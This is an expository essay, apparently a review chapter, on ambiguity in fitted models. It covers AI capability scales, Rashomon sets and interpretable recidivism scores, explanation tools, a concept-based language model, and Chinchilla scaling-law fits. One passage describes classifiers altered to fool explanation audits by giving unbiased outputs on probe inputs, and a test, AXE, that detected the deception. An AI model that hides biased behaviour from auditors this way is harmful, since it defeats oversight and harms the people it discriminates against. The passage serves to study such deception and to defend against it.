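σ is simpler than 38 curves that all have a kink at the same level of capability, which is a fair reason to prefer it. But Ho and colleagues also tried another simple curve, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for σ. The two curves space AI models differently. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, scores of 50%, 73% and 88% are equally spaced in capability under σ, but under the straight line the second step is only about two-thirds as large as the first. With many overlapping benchmarks the difference in spacing should be smaller, since most AI models are near the middle of some benchmark's curve.

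A model's estimated ability also depends on the floor and ceiling assumed for a benchmark. Ho and colleagues note that random guessing scores 25% on a four-option test, and that mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. A score of 88% puts an AI model 2.0 units above the benchmark's difficulty if the ceiling is 100%, but 3.8 units above it if the ceiling is 90%.

The better evidence for the speed-up comes from a measure with its own units, the "time horizon" estimated by the evaluation group METR. This is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues cite a possible fall in the time horizon's doubling time from seven months to four in 2024, a speed-up of 1.75 times. Epoch AI's 90% interval for its own ratio is wide, from 1.3 to 3.1. In simulations without acceleration, Ho and colleagues' detection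 method still reported acceleration 38% of the time on average.

Some claims depend less on the spacing. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a given capability about sixfold each year. They get this from e^(0.297/0.168), where 0.297 is the yearly gain in capability at fixed computing power and 0.168 is the gain from each e-fold increase in computing power. New anchors multiply both numbers by the same factor, so the result doesn't change. Whether two AI models are equally capable doesn't depend on spacing, so in principle the claim could still hold if the scale were stretched unevenly. But the estimate assumes that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of computing power, and the estimated factor ranges from 1 to 50 across different families of AI models.

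Researchers already use the gaps between scores. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that the median academic paper evaluating language models tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available. It describes this gap as about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, a comparison that holds for any anchors. It also reports that the gap is growing by 4.07 points a year. Some of that growth could come from the scale. By Epoch AI's figures, the same one-year delay in testing a model would have put a paper about 8 points behind before April 2024 and about 15 points behind after it.

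The spacing between scores can also change when the ranking barely does. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built a similar scale to estimate how fast the price of AI falls at constant quality. Removing six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data left the ranking almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998. But the estimated annual fall in the logarithm of price shrank by 0.40 under one treatment of measurement error and 0.51 under another. Under the treatment Zhu chose in advance, it shrank by 0.17, from 0.51, with a margin of error that included zero.

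Small leads can be uncertain on any scale. ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead on the index with 161 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160. In Epoch AI's analysis of progress up to December 2025, the intervals around the leading models were mostly between three and eight points wide. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 had no intervals because their scores are fixed by definition. Their abilities are no better known than those of other models, and the uncertainty about them appears in the other models' intervals.

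Calling one AI model "twice as able" as another requires a scale with a natural zero. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) proposes one in bits. The difficulty of continuing a sequence is the length in bits of a description of its pattern, as measured by a reference language model, plus the logarithm of the number of steps needed to work it out. Ability on this scale correlated with the ECI at 0.76 across twelve AI models. A problem of 40 bits is twice as difficult as one of 20 bits in this sense, but a blind search for its solution would take about a million times as long. The number of bits also depends on the reference model, since different patterns would have short descriptions under another language model.

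## Choosing a readable model when many fit equally well

The ambiguities so far have mostly been between different parameter settings of one formula, but formulas that use different variables can also predict about equally well. Breiman (2001) named this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts about a crime but give very different accounts of what happened. A Rashomon set consists of all models of a given kind whose error is within a small tolerance, such as 1%, of the best model's error.

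Breiman took large Rashomon sets as a warning against drawing conclusions about nature from any single formula. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin sees them as good news, because a large set of accurate models probably includes some that a person can read. These positions are compatible, because when more models fit equally well, it is more likely that one of them is simple, but there is less reason to think that this one describes how the world works.

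### The case for readable models

Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* is about decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. Organisations often make these with a black box and add a simpler model that approximates it, which they present as an explanation. Rudin objects that the approximation has to be wrong somewhere, since if it always matched the black box, nobody would need the black box. If it agrees 90% of the time, it misdescribes one decision in ten. With a readable model, the formula that people inspect is the one used to make the decision.

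She also doubts that black boxes are usually more accurate on records with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped more, because it exposed mistakes in the data that her team could correct.

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains why simple models might often be among those that fit nearly equally well. When outcomes are noisy, people with identical records have different outcomes, so even the best model makes many mistakes and many others do nearly as well. Complicated functions also tend to have simpler functions close to them, as a smooth curve can run close to a wiggly one. A Rashomon set large enough to include a complicated function and everything near it will therefore include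 simpler functions. The argument holds only if there is enough noise and simple functions can approximate the complicated ones. Rudin doesn't extend it to tasks like image recognition, where labels have little noise and neural networks do much better.

Breiman believed that accuracy generally requires complexity, but some of his own results fit Rudin's account. He compared single decision trees, which classify each case through a series of questions, with "forests", which combine the votes of many trees. On a diabetes dataset, the forest had an error rate of 24.2% and the single tree 25.3%. On letter recognition, where there is much less noise, the forest's error rate was 3.4% and the tree's was 12.4%. A breast cancer dataset fits Rudin's account less well, because the forest's error rate was 2.9%, about half the tree's 5.9%. Rudin answers such results by arguing that Breiman's software chose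 splits by rules of thumb, so it could miss a better tree of a similar size.

### Three rules against 137 features

Scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend are the standard example in this dispute. American courts use a proprietary score called COMPAS for bail and parole decisions. Rudin compares it with a list of rules found by a program called CORELS, which minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule:

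- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On records from Broward County, Florida, *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports an average accuracy of 66.5% for its rule lists and 66.0% for COMPAS. Both figures varied by about two percentage points across ten test sets, so neither was clearly more accurate. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that a linear formula with two features did nearly as well as COMPAS, which uses 137 features. They also asked 400 people recruited online to make predictions from short descriptions of defendants. According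 to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, these people were 62% accurate overall, compared with 65% for COMPAS. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) added data from Kentucky. Several readable models matched the black-box models and were more accurate than both COMPAS and the Arnold PSA, another score in use.

This is good evidence that courts don't need a black box for this task, but all of these accuracy figures are low. In the Florida data used in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020), 45.5% of defendants counted as reoffending. A model that predicted that no one would reoffend would have been right 54.5% of the time.

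Two equally accurate models can also disagree about individual people. Two yes-or-no models disagree about a defendant when exactly one of them is wrong. With error rates of 33.5% and 34.0%, the rule list and COMPAS could disagree about anywhere from 0.5% to 67.5% of defendants.

### Fourteen variables in three equations

In Breiman's main example, a researcher has 30 variables and wants the best linear formula that uses five of them. There are 142,506 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the formulas have errors within 1% of the lowest. The three equations he prints as examples use 14 different variables between them. Only one variable appears twice, with a weight of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another. He writes that each equation "tells a different story about which variables are important."

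Trees and neural networks behaved similarly in his experiments. When he removed a random 2–3% of the data, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same error. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting weights, he got 32 distinct solutions with about equal error.

People do treat such models as findings. In the late 1970s Breiman studied why criminal cases in Colorado took so long, and showed a decision tree to the state's judges. One of its splits separated out "District N", where delays were longer. As Breiman left, he heard one judge tell another that he had known the people in District N were dragging their feet. But the tree didn't show why the delays there were longer. The district might have had harder cases, and another tree with the same error might have split on the type of case instead.

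### Two drugs given together

Equally accurate formulas can imply different treatments. Suppose a hospital gives patients two drugs, A and B, in nearly proportional doses (correlation 0.98). Let x₁ and x₂ be the doses of A and B, each measured in standard deviations from its average, and let y measure recovery.

| Formula | Drug B appears | Predicted recovery when both doses are 1 | Predicted recovery if B alone returns to 0 |
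|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | Irrelevant | 2 | 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ | Helpful | 2 | 1 |
| 3x₁ − x₂ | Harmful | 2 | 3 |

The formula 2x₁ differs from each of the others by x₁ − x₂ or its negative. That difference has a variance of 2 − 2 × 0.98 = 0.04, so the predictions typically differ by 0.2, while each formula's predictions vary between patients with a standard deviation of about 2. If 2x₁ is the true formula and random noise has a variance of 4, the average squared errors are 4.00, 4.04 and 4.04. All three formulas have errors within 1% of the lowest, as does every formula between them, so the weight on drug B can be anything from −1 to 1.

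The two weights are structurally identifiable because the correlation is less than 1, but they are not practically identifiable with 100 patients. The standard error of the weight on B is about 1.0, too large to distinguish the three formulas. The sum of the two weights is 2 in every formula, with a standard error of 0.2, so the hospital can predict quite well how patients will do if it raises both doses together. To estimate the weight on B as precisely as if the doses were uncorrelated, it would need about 25 times as many patients, since 1/(1 − 0.98²) is 25.3. A trial that changed only the dose of B would be faster.

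A program that penalizes longer formulas will select 2x₁. This is a good choice for predicting recovery from as few measurements as possible. But if the true formula were x₁ + x₂, leaving out drug B would raise the error by only about 1%, so a program that requires a larger improvement for each extra term would still leave it out. A doctor who stopped giving B because it wasn't in the formula would be acting on the program's rule for keeping formulas short.

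Rudin doesn't claim that a readable model has to describe causes. In her example, past crimes help to predict future ones without causing them. To learn about causes, she recommends methods that don't depend on a single formula. One of them, the Rashomon Importance Distribution, fits many good models to resampled versions of the data and gives a range for each variable's importance. For drug B that range should be wide, which would be correct. She also recommends matching people who are almost identical except for the variable of interest. The hospital would struggle to find such patients, because the dose of B has a standard deviation of only 0.2 among people on the same dose of A.

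### One function, two sets of main effects

Many readable scores are additive models. The model looks up a number for each input on that input's own curve and adds the numbers together:

score = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each curve is called a main effect, and people can read it off a graph. Some additive models also include interaction terms, such as f₁₂(x₁, x₂), for inputs that matter in combination. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* that effects can then move between the curves and the interaction terms without changing any prediction.

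Suppose x₁ is 1 for defendants under 25 and x₂ is 1 for those with a previous arrest, and both are otherwise 0. A score that gives one point to people who are both young and previously arrested is x₁·x₂. It is also exactly equal to x₁ + x₂ − 1 + (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂):

| Defendant | x₁·x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, no arrest | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Young, no arrest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
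| Older, arrested | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Young, arrested | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the short version, youth matters only in combination with a previous arrest. In the long version, youth adds a point whether or not the person has been arrested before, and people who are neither young nor previously arrested also get a point. The two versions are the same function, unlike the drug formulas, so no trial or larger dataset could provide evidence for one over the other.

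Even the choice of zero point for the inputs can determine whether a formula has main effects. The formula x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ has two main-effect terms, x₁ and x₂. If a researcher moves the zero point of both inputs down by one unit, the new inputs are z₁ = x₁ + 1 and z₂ = x₂ + 1, and the same formula becomes z₁z₂ − 1, which has none.

Lengerich and colleagues choose among the equally well-fitting versions of a model with a convention called the functional ANOVA, which assigns as much of the score as possible to the simpler terms. Each main effect must average to zero over the population, and the interaction must average to zero over either input while the other stays fixed.

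If the four kinds of defendant are equally common, the constant f₀ is the average score, 0.25. Young defendants average 0.5, so the main effect of youth is +0.25 for them and −0.25 for older defendants. The main effect of a previous arrest is the same size. The remaining interaction is +0.25 for people with both characteristics or neither and −0.25 for people with exactly one. For a young defendant with an arrest, the four terms add up to the correct score, 1.

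This version is unique for each population but changes between populations. Suppose only a tenth of defendants have a previous arrest, and age is unrelated to arrests. The average gap between young and older defendants falls from 0.5 to 0.1, while the gap for a previous arrest stays at 0.5. Two courts with different defendants could therefore use the same score and correctly publish very different effects of youth. Those numbers are useful as averages for each court's defendants, but a reader who mistakes them for properties of the score will think the courts use different rules.

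The choice of version can make a large difference in real models. Lengerich and colleagues trained a model on Californian house prices in which the interaction between latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. This result, which came from the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco, disappeared after they applied the convention. In their models of the COMPAS data, the strength of the main effects varied considerably with the population they assumed.

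### Accurate models with contradictory curves

Additive models can also differ in ways that rewriting them cannot reconcile. Chang and colleagues used a range of algorithms to fit such models to ten datasets. On the Florida recidivism data, six of the algorithms had AUCs between 0.742 and 0.745, a much smaller spread than among repeated runs of any one of them. But their curves differed in ways that matter to a court. The model from an algorithm that concentrates on a few strong inputs showed almost no effect of race, while the model built from smooth curves called splines showed a strong effect. The spline model also showed risk rising steeply with length of stay, where a third algorithm's model showed no effect.

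The disagreement about race resembles the one about drug B. If race is correlated with other inputs, an algorithm that prefers few inputs can leave race out and attribute its effect to the others. Chang and colleagues warn that the curve for race can then be flat even when the data contain a racial pattern. They recommend that anyone looking for bias use algorithms that spread effects over more inputs.

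Preferring few inputs can also make predictions worse for small groups. On census data about income, the version that concentrated on a few inputs had 5% higher prediction loss overall than one that used more, but 19% higher loss for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other". On the recidivism data, its loss was 6% higher for Asian defendants, but there were only 31 of them, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

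Some odd-looking details of a curve are real features of the data. In intensive-care records, two of the algorithms found a sharp drop in the risk of death where a measure of blood oxygen equalled 332. Doctors often didn't take this measurement for healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. The spline curve was too smooth to show the drop.

Chang and colleagues give a similar explanation for dips in risk at blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, where doctors may begin more aggressive treatment. This evidence is weaker because, when they simulated data in which risk changed smoothly with blood pressure, the algorithms that had found the dips still produced a jump at 225 and a drop at 175.

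Researchers can sample from the Rashomon set itself instead of comparing a handful of algorithms. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) draws 100 different sets of curves for intensive-care data, with a tolerance of 1%. Many follow similar trends, and some vary. A trend that appears in nearly all of them is a safer finding than one from a single model, at least among models of this kind.

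Rudin suggests that experts can choose whichever of the equally well-fitting models they find most interpretable. That may produce a score doctors are willing to use, but the chosen curve will partly reflect what they already believed, much as Beck and Chang's priors did for reading. A doctor who expects risk to change smoothly would probably reject the drop at 332 and then never find out about the missing measurements.

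### What a defendant can contest

Rudin's strongest reply to this is that a court uses only one model, and if that model is readable, everyone can see exactly how it makes predictions. Suppose the rule list predicts that a 30-year-old will be arrested because he has four prior offences. If he can show that one of them belongs to someone else, the prediction changes to no arrest. A judge can also see that the rules leave out the seriousness of the current charge and can consider it separately. COMPAS leaves it out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

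Short formulas also give clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of those with three entries. The rules have these advantages whether or not they describe why people commit crimes.

But an auditor can't find every problem by reading the formula. The rule list doesn't use race, but both it and COMPAS wrongly flag Black defendants much more often than white ones. To find this out, an auditor needs records of what happened to the defendants.

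A defendant may also object to the choice of formula. The first rule flags a 19-year-old man with no record, but not a woman of the same age with no record. Rudin's comparison with COMPAS lists sex as optional in the rule list. If a version without it predicts equally well, the developers can't use the data to justify choosing the version that flags him. They would have to defend that choice on other grounds, such as fairness. Because programs can now list every good small decision tree for a dataset, the developers could at least tell him what share of those trees flag him, which might be 95% or only 30%.

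Some models give only part of the population a readable decision. In *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) study hybrid models, which apply a few rules to some people and send everyone else to a black box. One of their examples, trained on the COMPAS data, has three rules that all apply only to people aged 24 or over, so every younger defendant goes to a random forest.

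They also measured how arbitrary this routing is. If a share p of the near-best hybrid models would give a person a readable decision, the arbitrariness for that person is 1 − 2|p − ½|. It is 0 when all the models agree and 1 when they split evenly. On real datasets, some people's access to a readable decision depended heavily on which near-best model the developers picked, and the models sent most members of some demographic groups to the black box. For some types of hybrid model, adding a limit on the gap between groups reduced that gap substantially with little loss of accuracy.

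### Whether explanations tell the models apart

Anyone can see the difference between 2x₁ and x₁ + x₂ by reading them. To compare black-box models with similar accuracy, people have to rely on explanation tools such as SHAP and LIME, which score how much each input contributed to a prediction.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, find that the usual measures for grading explanation tools can fail to reward a tool for showing how models differ. For linear models, these measures check whether an explanation ranks the inputs in the same order as the model's weights and gives them the right signs. Any given explanation therefore gets the same grade for a model with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 as for one with weights of 0.5 and 0.3, although the first input counts 2.3 times as much as the second in one model and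 1.7 times as much in the other.

Their alternative, AXE, keeps only the input variables that an explanation names as important and tests how well the model's outputs can be predicted from similar cases. They tried it on discriminatory models that had been altered to hide their bias by giving unbiased outputs on the unrealistic inputs that explanation tools use as probes, and AXE detected the deception every time.

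A test like this is less likely to expose a wrong explanation when inputs are correlated. Suppose a model approves everyone whose x₁ is above average, and an explanation wrongly credits x₂. If the inputs are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.98, predicting approval whenever x₂ is above average matches the model's decision about 94% of the time. The correct explanation would score only slightly higher.

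Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, checked explanations against the models' behaviour. They trained 85 models on house prices and on wine quality, and kept the 16 and 27, respectively, with errors within 15% of the best. When they compared pairs of models, SHAP ranked a different input highest for each model in 10–12% of comparisons. If those differences were real, each model should have reacted more strongly than the other to a change in its own top input. The models did not react this way in 76% of the cases for house prices and 66% for wine, close to what random explanations would give.

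LIME ranked the same input first for nearly all the models. Spieker and colleagues can't yet tell whether the models depended on the same input or LIME failed to detect their differences. They used only two datasets, and their 15% tolerance is loose. Still, an auditor who saw two SHAP charts differ would have little reason to conclude that the models worked differently. Separate problems arise when several explanations fit a single trained network.

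### Language models built from named concepts

Developers can also narrow the Rashomon set during training, by allowing only models with a readable part. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs did this with Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). Rudin says complex networks dominate in areas such as language, so her argument from noise gives no reason to expect a readable language model to be equally accurate.

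Like other language models, Steerling-8B gives every possible word a score before choosing one. Its last stage calculates each score by adding contributions from named concepts, plus a remainder for whatever those concepts don't cover. The sum is exact, so a user can see how much each concept added to the score, and can also suppress a concept and see how the output changes.

The concept names come from extra labels. Madsen and colleagues built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and trained a separate program to mark where they occur in over a trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) of training text. Many networks could predict the text about equally well, and the labels favour those whose internal quantities match the named concepts. The class labels that make hidden factors identifiable in generative models have a similar role.

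The constraint seems to reduce performance by a fairly small amount. Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. In smaller models, Madsen and colleagues found a fixed drop in performance that didn't grow as they increased training compute about a thousandfold, and the models' concepts matched the human labels better with scale.

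The exact sum explains only the last stage of the calculation. For example, it can show the user that "contract law" added two points to a word's score, but not how a large neural network identified the passage as contract law. The concept is also defined by whatever the labelling program marked as contract law, including its mistakes.

Concepts that usually occur together could cause the same problem as the two drugs. If "contract law" and "legal writing" appear in almost the same passages, one trained model might attribute a prediction mostly to "contract law" and another mostly to "legal writing", even though the two models make nearly identical predictions and each model's contributions add up exactly to its output. Developers could measure how well the labels prevent this by training the model twice from different random starts and comparing the contributions for the same words.

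## Scaling laws fitted at one ratio of data to model size

Training a large language model costs too much for developers to build several sizes and keep the best. They train small models instead, record how well each one predicts text, and fit a formula that they extrapolate to the size they can afford. They call such a formula a scaling law, and the most widely used one has three terms:

L = A·N^−α + B·D^−β + E

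L is the loss, which measures how badly the language model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, or adjustable values, in the model, and D is the number of training tokens. The formula has five parameters of its own, A, B, α, β and E, usually called coefficients.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published this version in 2022, in a paper known as Chinchilla, after the model they built with it. They trained over 400 models with 44 million to 16 billion parameters (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*). They concluded that developers should increase model size and data together, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

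### What developers read from the coefficients

*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 scaling-law papers, spells out the plain meaning of each term. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data and computing power. A·N^−α is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B·D^−β is the extra loss from having too little data.

Developers use the formula to forecast the loss of a larger model and to decide how to divide a computing budget between model size and data. Training takes roughly C = 6ND operations, so a 1% larger model costs as much as 1% more data. At the best division the two reduce the loss equally, which means

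α·A·N^−α = β·B·D^−β

Solving this for N shows that the best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, then with 100 times the compute, the best model should be ten times as large and trained on ten times as much text.

### Two fits to the same runs

Suppose a lab trains every model on 20 tokens per parameter, so that D = 20N, and both exponents are 0.3. Since 20^−0.3 is 0.407, the formula becomes

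L = (A + 0.407·B)·N^−0.3 + E

A and B now appear only in the sum in brackets. When the ratio k is fixed and the exponents are equal, the runs determine ψ = A + B·k^−α but not A or B individually. For example, ψ is 563 whether (A, B) is (400, 400) or (200, 891). Both settings predict the same loss for every model the lab has trained and every larger one it might train at 20 tokens per parameter.

With equal exponents, the best ratio D/N is (B/A)^(1/α), which is 1 token per parameter for (400, 400) and about 146 for (200, 891). A ratio of 20 is therefore too high for the first pair and too low for the second. The table compares three ways to use the compute needed to train a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. It leaves out E, which is the same throughout.

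| Parameters | Tokens | Loss above E with (400, 400) | Loss above E with (200, 891) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 billion | 4.5 billion | 1.02 | 1.39 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 370 million | 54 billion | 1.32 | 1.07 |

The settings also differ in how much of the loss is due to limited model size. At 20 tokens per parameter, that share of the loss above E is 71% with (400, 400) and 36% with (200, 891). With another setting, (281, 691), 20 is the best ratio, so a lab could easily take its fit as confirmation of the ratio it had already chosen. As with the learning model that needed rest periods and varied practice, more runs at the same ratio won't distinguish the settings. One run at the highest or lowest ratio in the table probably would, because the predicted losses there differ by 0.25 or more.

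### Nearly equal exponents

Fitted exponents are rarely exactly equal. The Chinchilla paper reported about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β. At a single ratio, the two terms are then different powers of N, and perfect data would reveal both powers but not which belongs to model size and which to data. Swapping the exponents, and replacing A with B·k^−β and B with A·k^α, gives exactly the same curve. Yet with 100 times the compute, the optimal model is 8 times as large under the original exponents and 12.5 times as large under the swapped ones.

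Measured losses are also noisy. Because the exponents are so close, the ratio of the two terms scales as N^0.06, so it changes by only about 18% over a fifteenfold range of model sizes. If A is too high, a lower B can offset the error almost exactly.

Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, work out how bad this gets. Think of the misfit as a landscape over all pairs of A and B, with the best fit at its lowest point. Near-ties turn that landscape into a long valley, steep across and almost flat along the bottom. The condition number, κ, is the steepest curvature divided by the shallowest. When all runs share one ratio,

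κ grows as 1/ε², where ε = |α − β|

so halving the gap between the exponents roughly quadruples κ. The square comes from the way fitting programs measure misfit. For small ε, N^ε is close to 1 + ε·ln N, so the part of B's effect that A can't imitate is proportional to ε, and the misfit depends on its square.

With Chinchilla's exponents and the model sizes that Kricheli and colleagues used, κ is between 1,000 and 10,000. Uncertainty scales with the square root of κ, so the fit is about 30 to 100 times less certain along the valley than across it. This calculation treats α, β and E as known. When all five coefficients are free, the computed confidence interval for A is on the order of 10,000 times as wide as the one for ψ. A lab would need roughly a hundred million times as many runs to narrow the interval for A to that width by repetition alone. Kricheli and colleagues call the result a sloppy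 model, a term borrowed from biologists.

### A fan of ratios against a grid

To test the practical effect, Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 language models with 5 to 77 million parameters on five collections of English text. They fitted four scaling laws, including Chinchilla's, to two sets of runs. One set covered 12 ratios of data to model size, from 1 to 5 tokens per parameter. The other combined ten model sizes with 12 amounts of data, so its ratios reached about 55 tokens per parameter, for the smallest model on the largest dataset. They then used each fit to predict the losses of models in neither set.

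The grid predicted better than the fan in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons. Its typical error was 0.156, compared with 0.237 for the fan. The fan had fitted its own training runs more closely than the grid had fitted its own, so a closer fit to the training runs did not indicate better predictions.

This is strong evidence for varied runs in small models, but only indirect evidence about the single ratio, because the mathematical result about prediction covers one ratio and the fan had twelve. The 1,500 comparisons also reuse the same trained models. They cover 50 combinations of text, formula and training stage, each repeated with 30 random seeds for the fitting software, and the grid won 49 of the 50. It won 98.7% of comparisons on held-out models away from the fan's pattern, and 72.1% on those that continued it. When Kricheli and colleagues matched the number of runs and tried fans of 1 to 12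 ratios, varied designs won 68.5% of comparisons for the Chinchilla formula, and about half on the two specialised text collections. They write that uncertainty in the coefficients doesn't fully explain these wins. Some of the error comes from the formulas having the wrong shape.

The DataDecide project, which trained all its models on 100 tokens per parameter, provides a more direct example. Kricheli and colleagues report that a five-coefficient formula with separate terms for model size and data had an average error of 231% on the project's larger models, compared with 6.5% for a formula that used only total compute.

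A fit that predicts better doesn't necessarily have more accurate coefficients. On Wikipedia text, the fan's fit of the Chinchilla formula implied that the best model size grows as C^0.36, while the grid's fit implied C^0.68. With a hundred times the budget, the best model would be 5 times as large according to the first fit and 23 times as large according to the second. The grid's exponent isn't necessarily right either, because its fit put E at zero, the lowest value allowed, which would mean a large enough model could predict Wikipedia perfectly. How E is handled can strongly affect the exponents. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reports that leaving E out changed the fitted exponent for model size by nearly a factor of two in a family of six public models.

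The experiment also used one architecture, one training recipe and models far smaller than those used in practice. Kricheli and colleagues looked for the same effect in 984 runs from five public releases, with models of up to 16 billion parameters. Varied subsets of runs beat narrow ones of equal size in only 47% of pairs. Even the varied subsets had too little spread to meet the researchers' standard, so this was a weak test. The narrow subsets did worse as the difference in spread grew, but that pattern was no longer detectable after the researchers added five more releases.

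### Checking a design before training

The spread of ratios is known in advance, so a lab can check its plan before paying for any runs. At ratio k, the weight of B relative to A is roughly k^−β. If that weight hardly varies between runs, the runs can't separate A from B. The test in Kricheli and colleagues' paper requires

variance of k^−β ≥ (1 + mean of k^−2β)² / 100

where 100 is the highest condition number they are willing to accept. Suppose β is 0.28. Equal numbers of runs at 20 and 400 tokens per parameter give a condition number of about 82 and pass. Runs at 20 and 100 give about 208 and fail. This is a rough screen, and an exact calculation for the second plan, using ten of the researchers' own model sizes, gave 80.

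They applied the test to 24 published designs, and 13 failed. Three of those used a single ratio and would fail at any limit. The original Chinchilla runs passed comfortably, with a condition number of 18, because their ratios ran from 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla made the 20-to-1 ratio famous as advice for training one model. Later researchers who trained all their models at that ratio were using this advice as a plan for estimating a formula.

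The count of 13 failures depends on the exponents used in the test, and it falls to 10 if every design is tested with 0.28. Nine of the ten failures with more than one ratio have condition numbers between 120 and 380, so they exceed the limit by less than a factor of four. These designs determine the split between size and data only weakly, and how much that matters depends on the claim. For example, the MiniCPM project concluded from runs with only 10 to 60 tokens per parameter that developers should use 192, a claim that depends entirely on the split.

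### What survives in Chinchilla's data

Chinchilla's runs were varied enough to separate A from B, so small errors in the data should not change its coefficients much. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the parameter counts printed in the Chinchilla paper differ by up to 15.2% from those implied by its descriptions of the models. They refitted the formula with three versions of the counts. None of the five coefficients changed significantly, and the best ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed near 20.

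They then deliberately multiplied every parameter count by the same number, which changed A but left the exponents nearly unchanged. Doubling the counts, for example, raises A by about 27%. The size of A therefore means little by itself, because it depends on the unit used to count parameters, much as an ability score depends on the choice of scale.

Adding a constant to every count distorted the fit more. As the constant went from about −40 million to about +40 million, the fitted α rose from 0.199 to 0.481, and the best ratio began to change with the compute budget. That shift is large, since the smallest model had only 42 million parameters, but such an error could arise because researchers disagree about whether to count embedding parameters, the values that turn each token into numbers the network can use. In small two-layer models, Barkeshli and colleagues found that the best model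 size grows as C^0.74 without embedding parameters and roughly as the square root of C with them, where C is the compute budget. Reading α as the benefit of "more parameters" therefore requires knowing which parameters the researchers counted.

A formula can have the wrong shape even when its coefficients are well determined. Barkeshli and colleagues took 240 of Chinchilla's runs, fitted several kinds of model to 80% of them and predicted the rest. A small neural network and kernel regression, which predicts from nearby runs, each had almost half the average squared error of the Chinchilla formula. They concede that these fits are "not interpretable". The held-out runs were a random sample from the same range, so the result shows that the formula describes that range imperfectly, but not that a neural network would make better forecasts for a much larger model.

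They also fitted a separate curve to the runs at each model size. The exponent for data varied with model size, mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. The single β of 0.367 in their refit of the full formula is therefore a kind of average, and treating it as a constant of language learning probably reads too much into it.

The advice about compute budgets is much more reliable. The neural network implies that the best model size grows as C^0.482, and the refitted formula implies C^0.513, so a hundredfold budget calls for a model 9 or 11 times as large. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the refit's size term is 0.36 and its data term is 0.35, so the two are nearly equal even though B (2,144) is much larger than A (478). Judging whether size or data matters more therefore requires comparing the whole terms at a particular N and D, and Chinchilla's varied runs give some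 basis for doing so.

### Forecasts far beyond the runs

Forecasting the loss of a much larger model is harder, even when the ratio stays fixed. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the formula in the usual way to four published sets of runs, including Chinchilla's. They then searched for other coefficients that fitted at least as well, and compared the forecasts for models trained at 20 tokens per parameter using up to 300 times the largest computing budget in the data. Within each set, forecasts of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

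Some of this ambiguity came from poor searches for the best-fitting coefficients. The usual fits had errors between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible, so a better search would rule out some of the alternatives, but not necessarily enough. In a simulated example, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits within 1% of the best error whose forecasts still differed by a factor of 75. They propose an algorithm that eliminates whole regions of coefficient values and reports the full range of forecasts from every near-best fit. A lab planning an expensive training run would learn more from that range than from a single curve.

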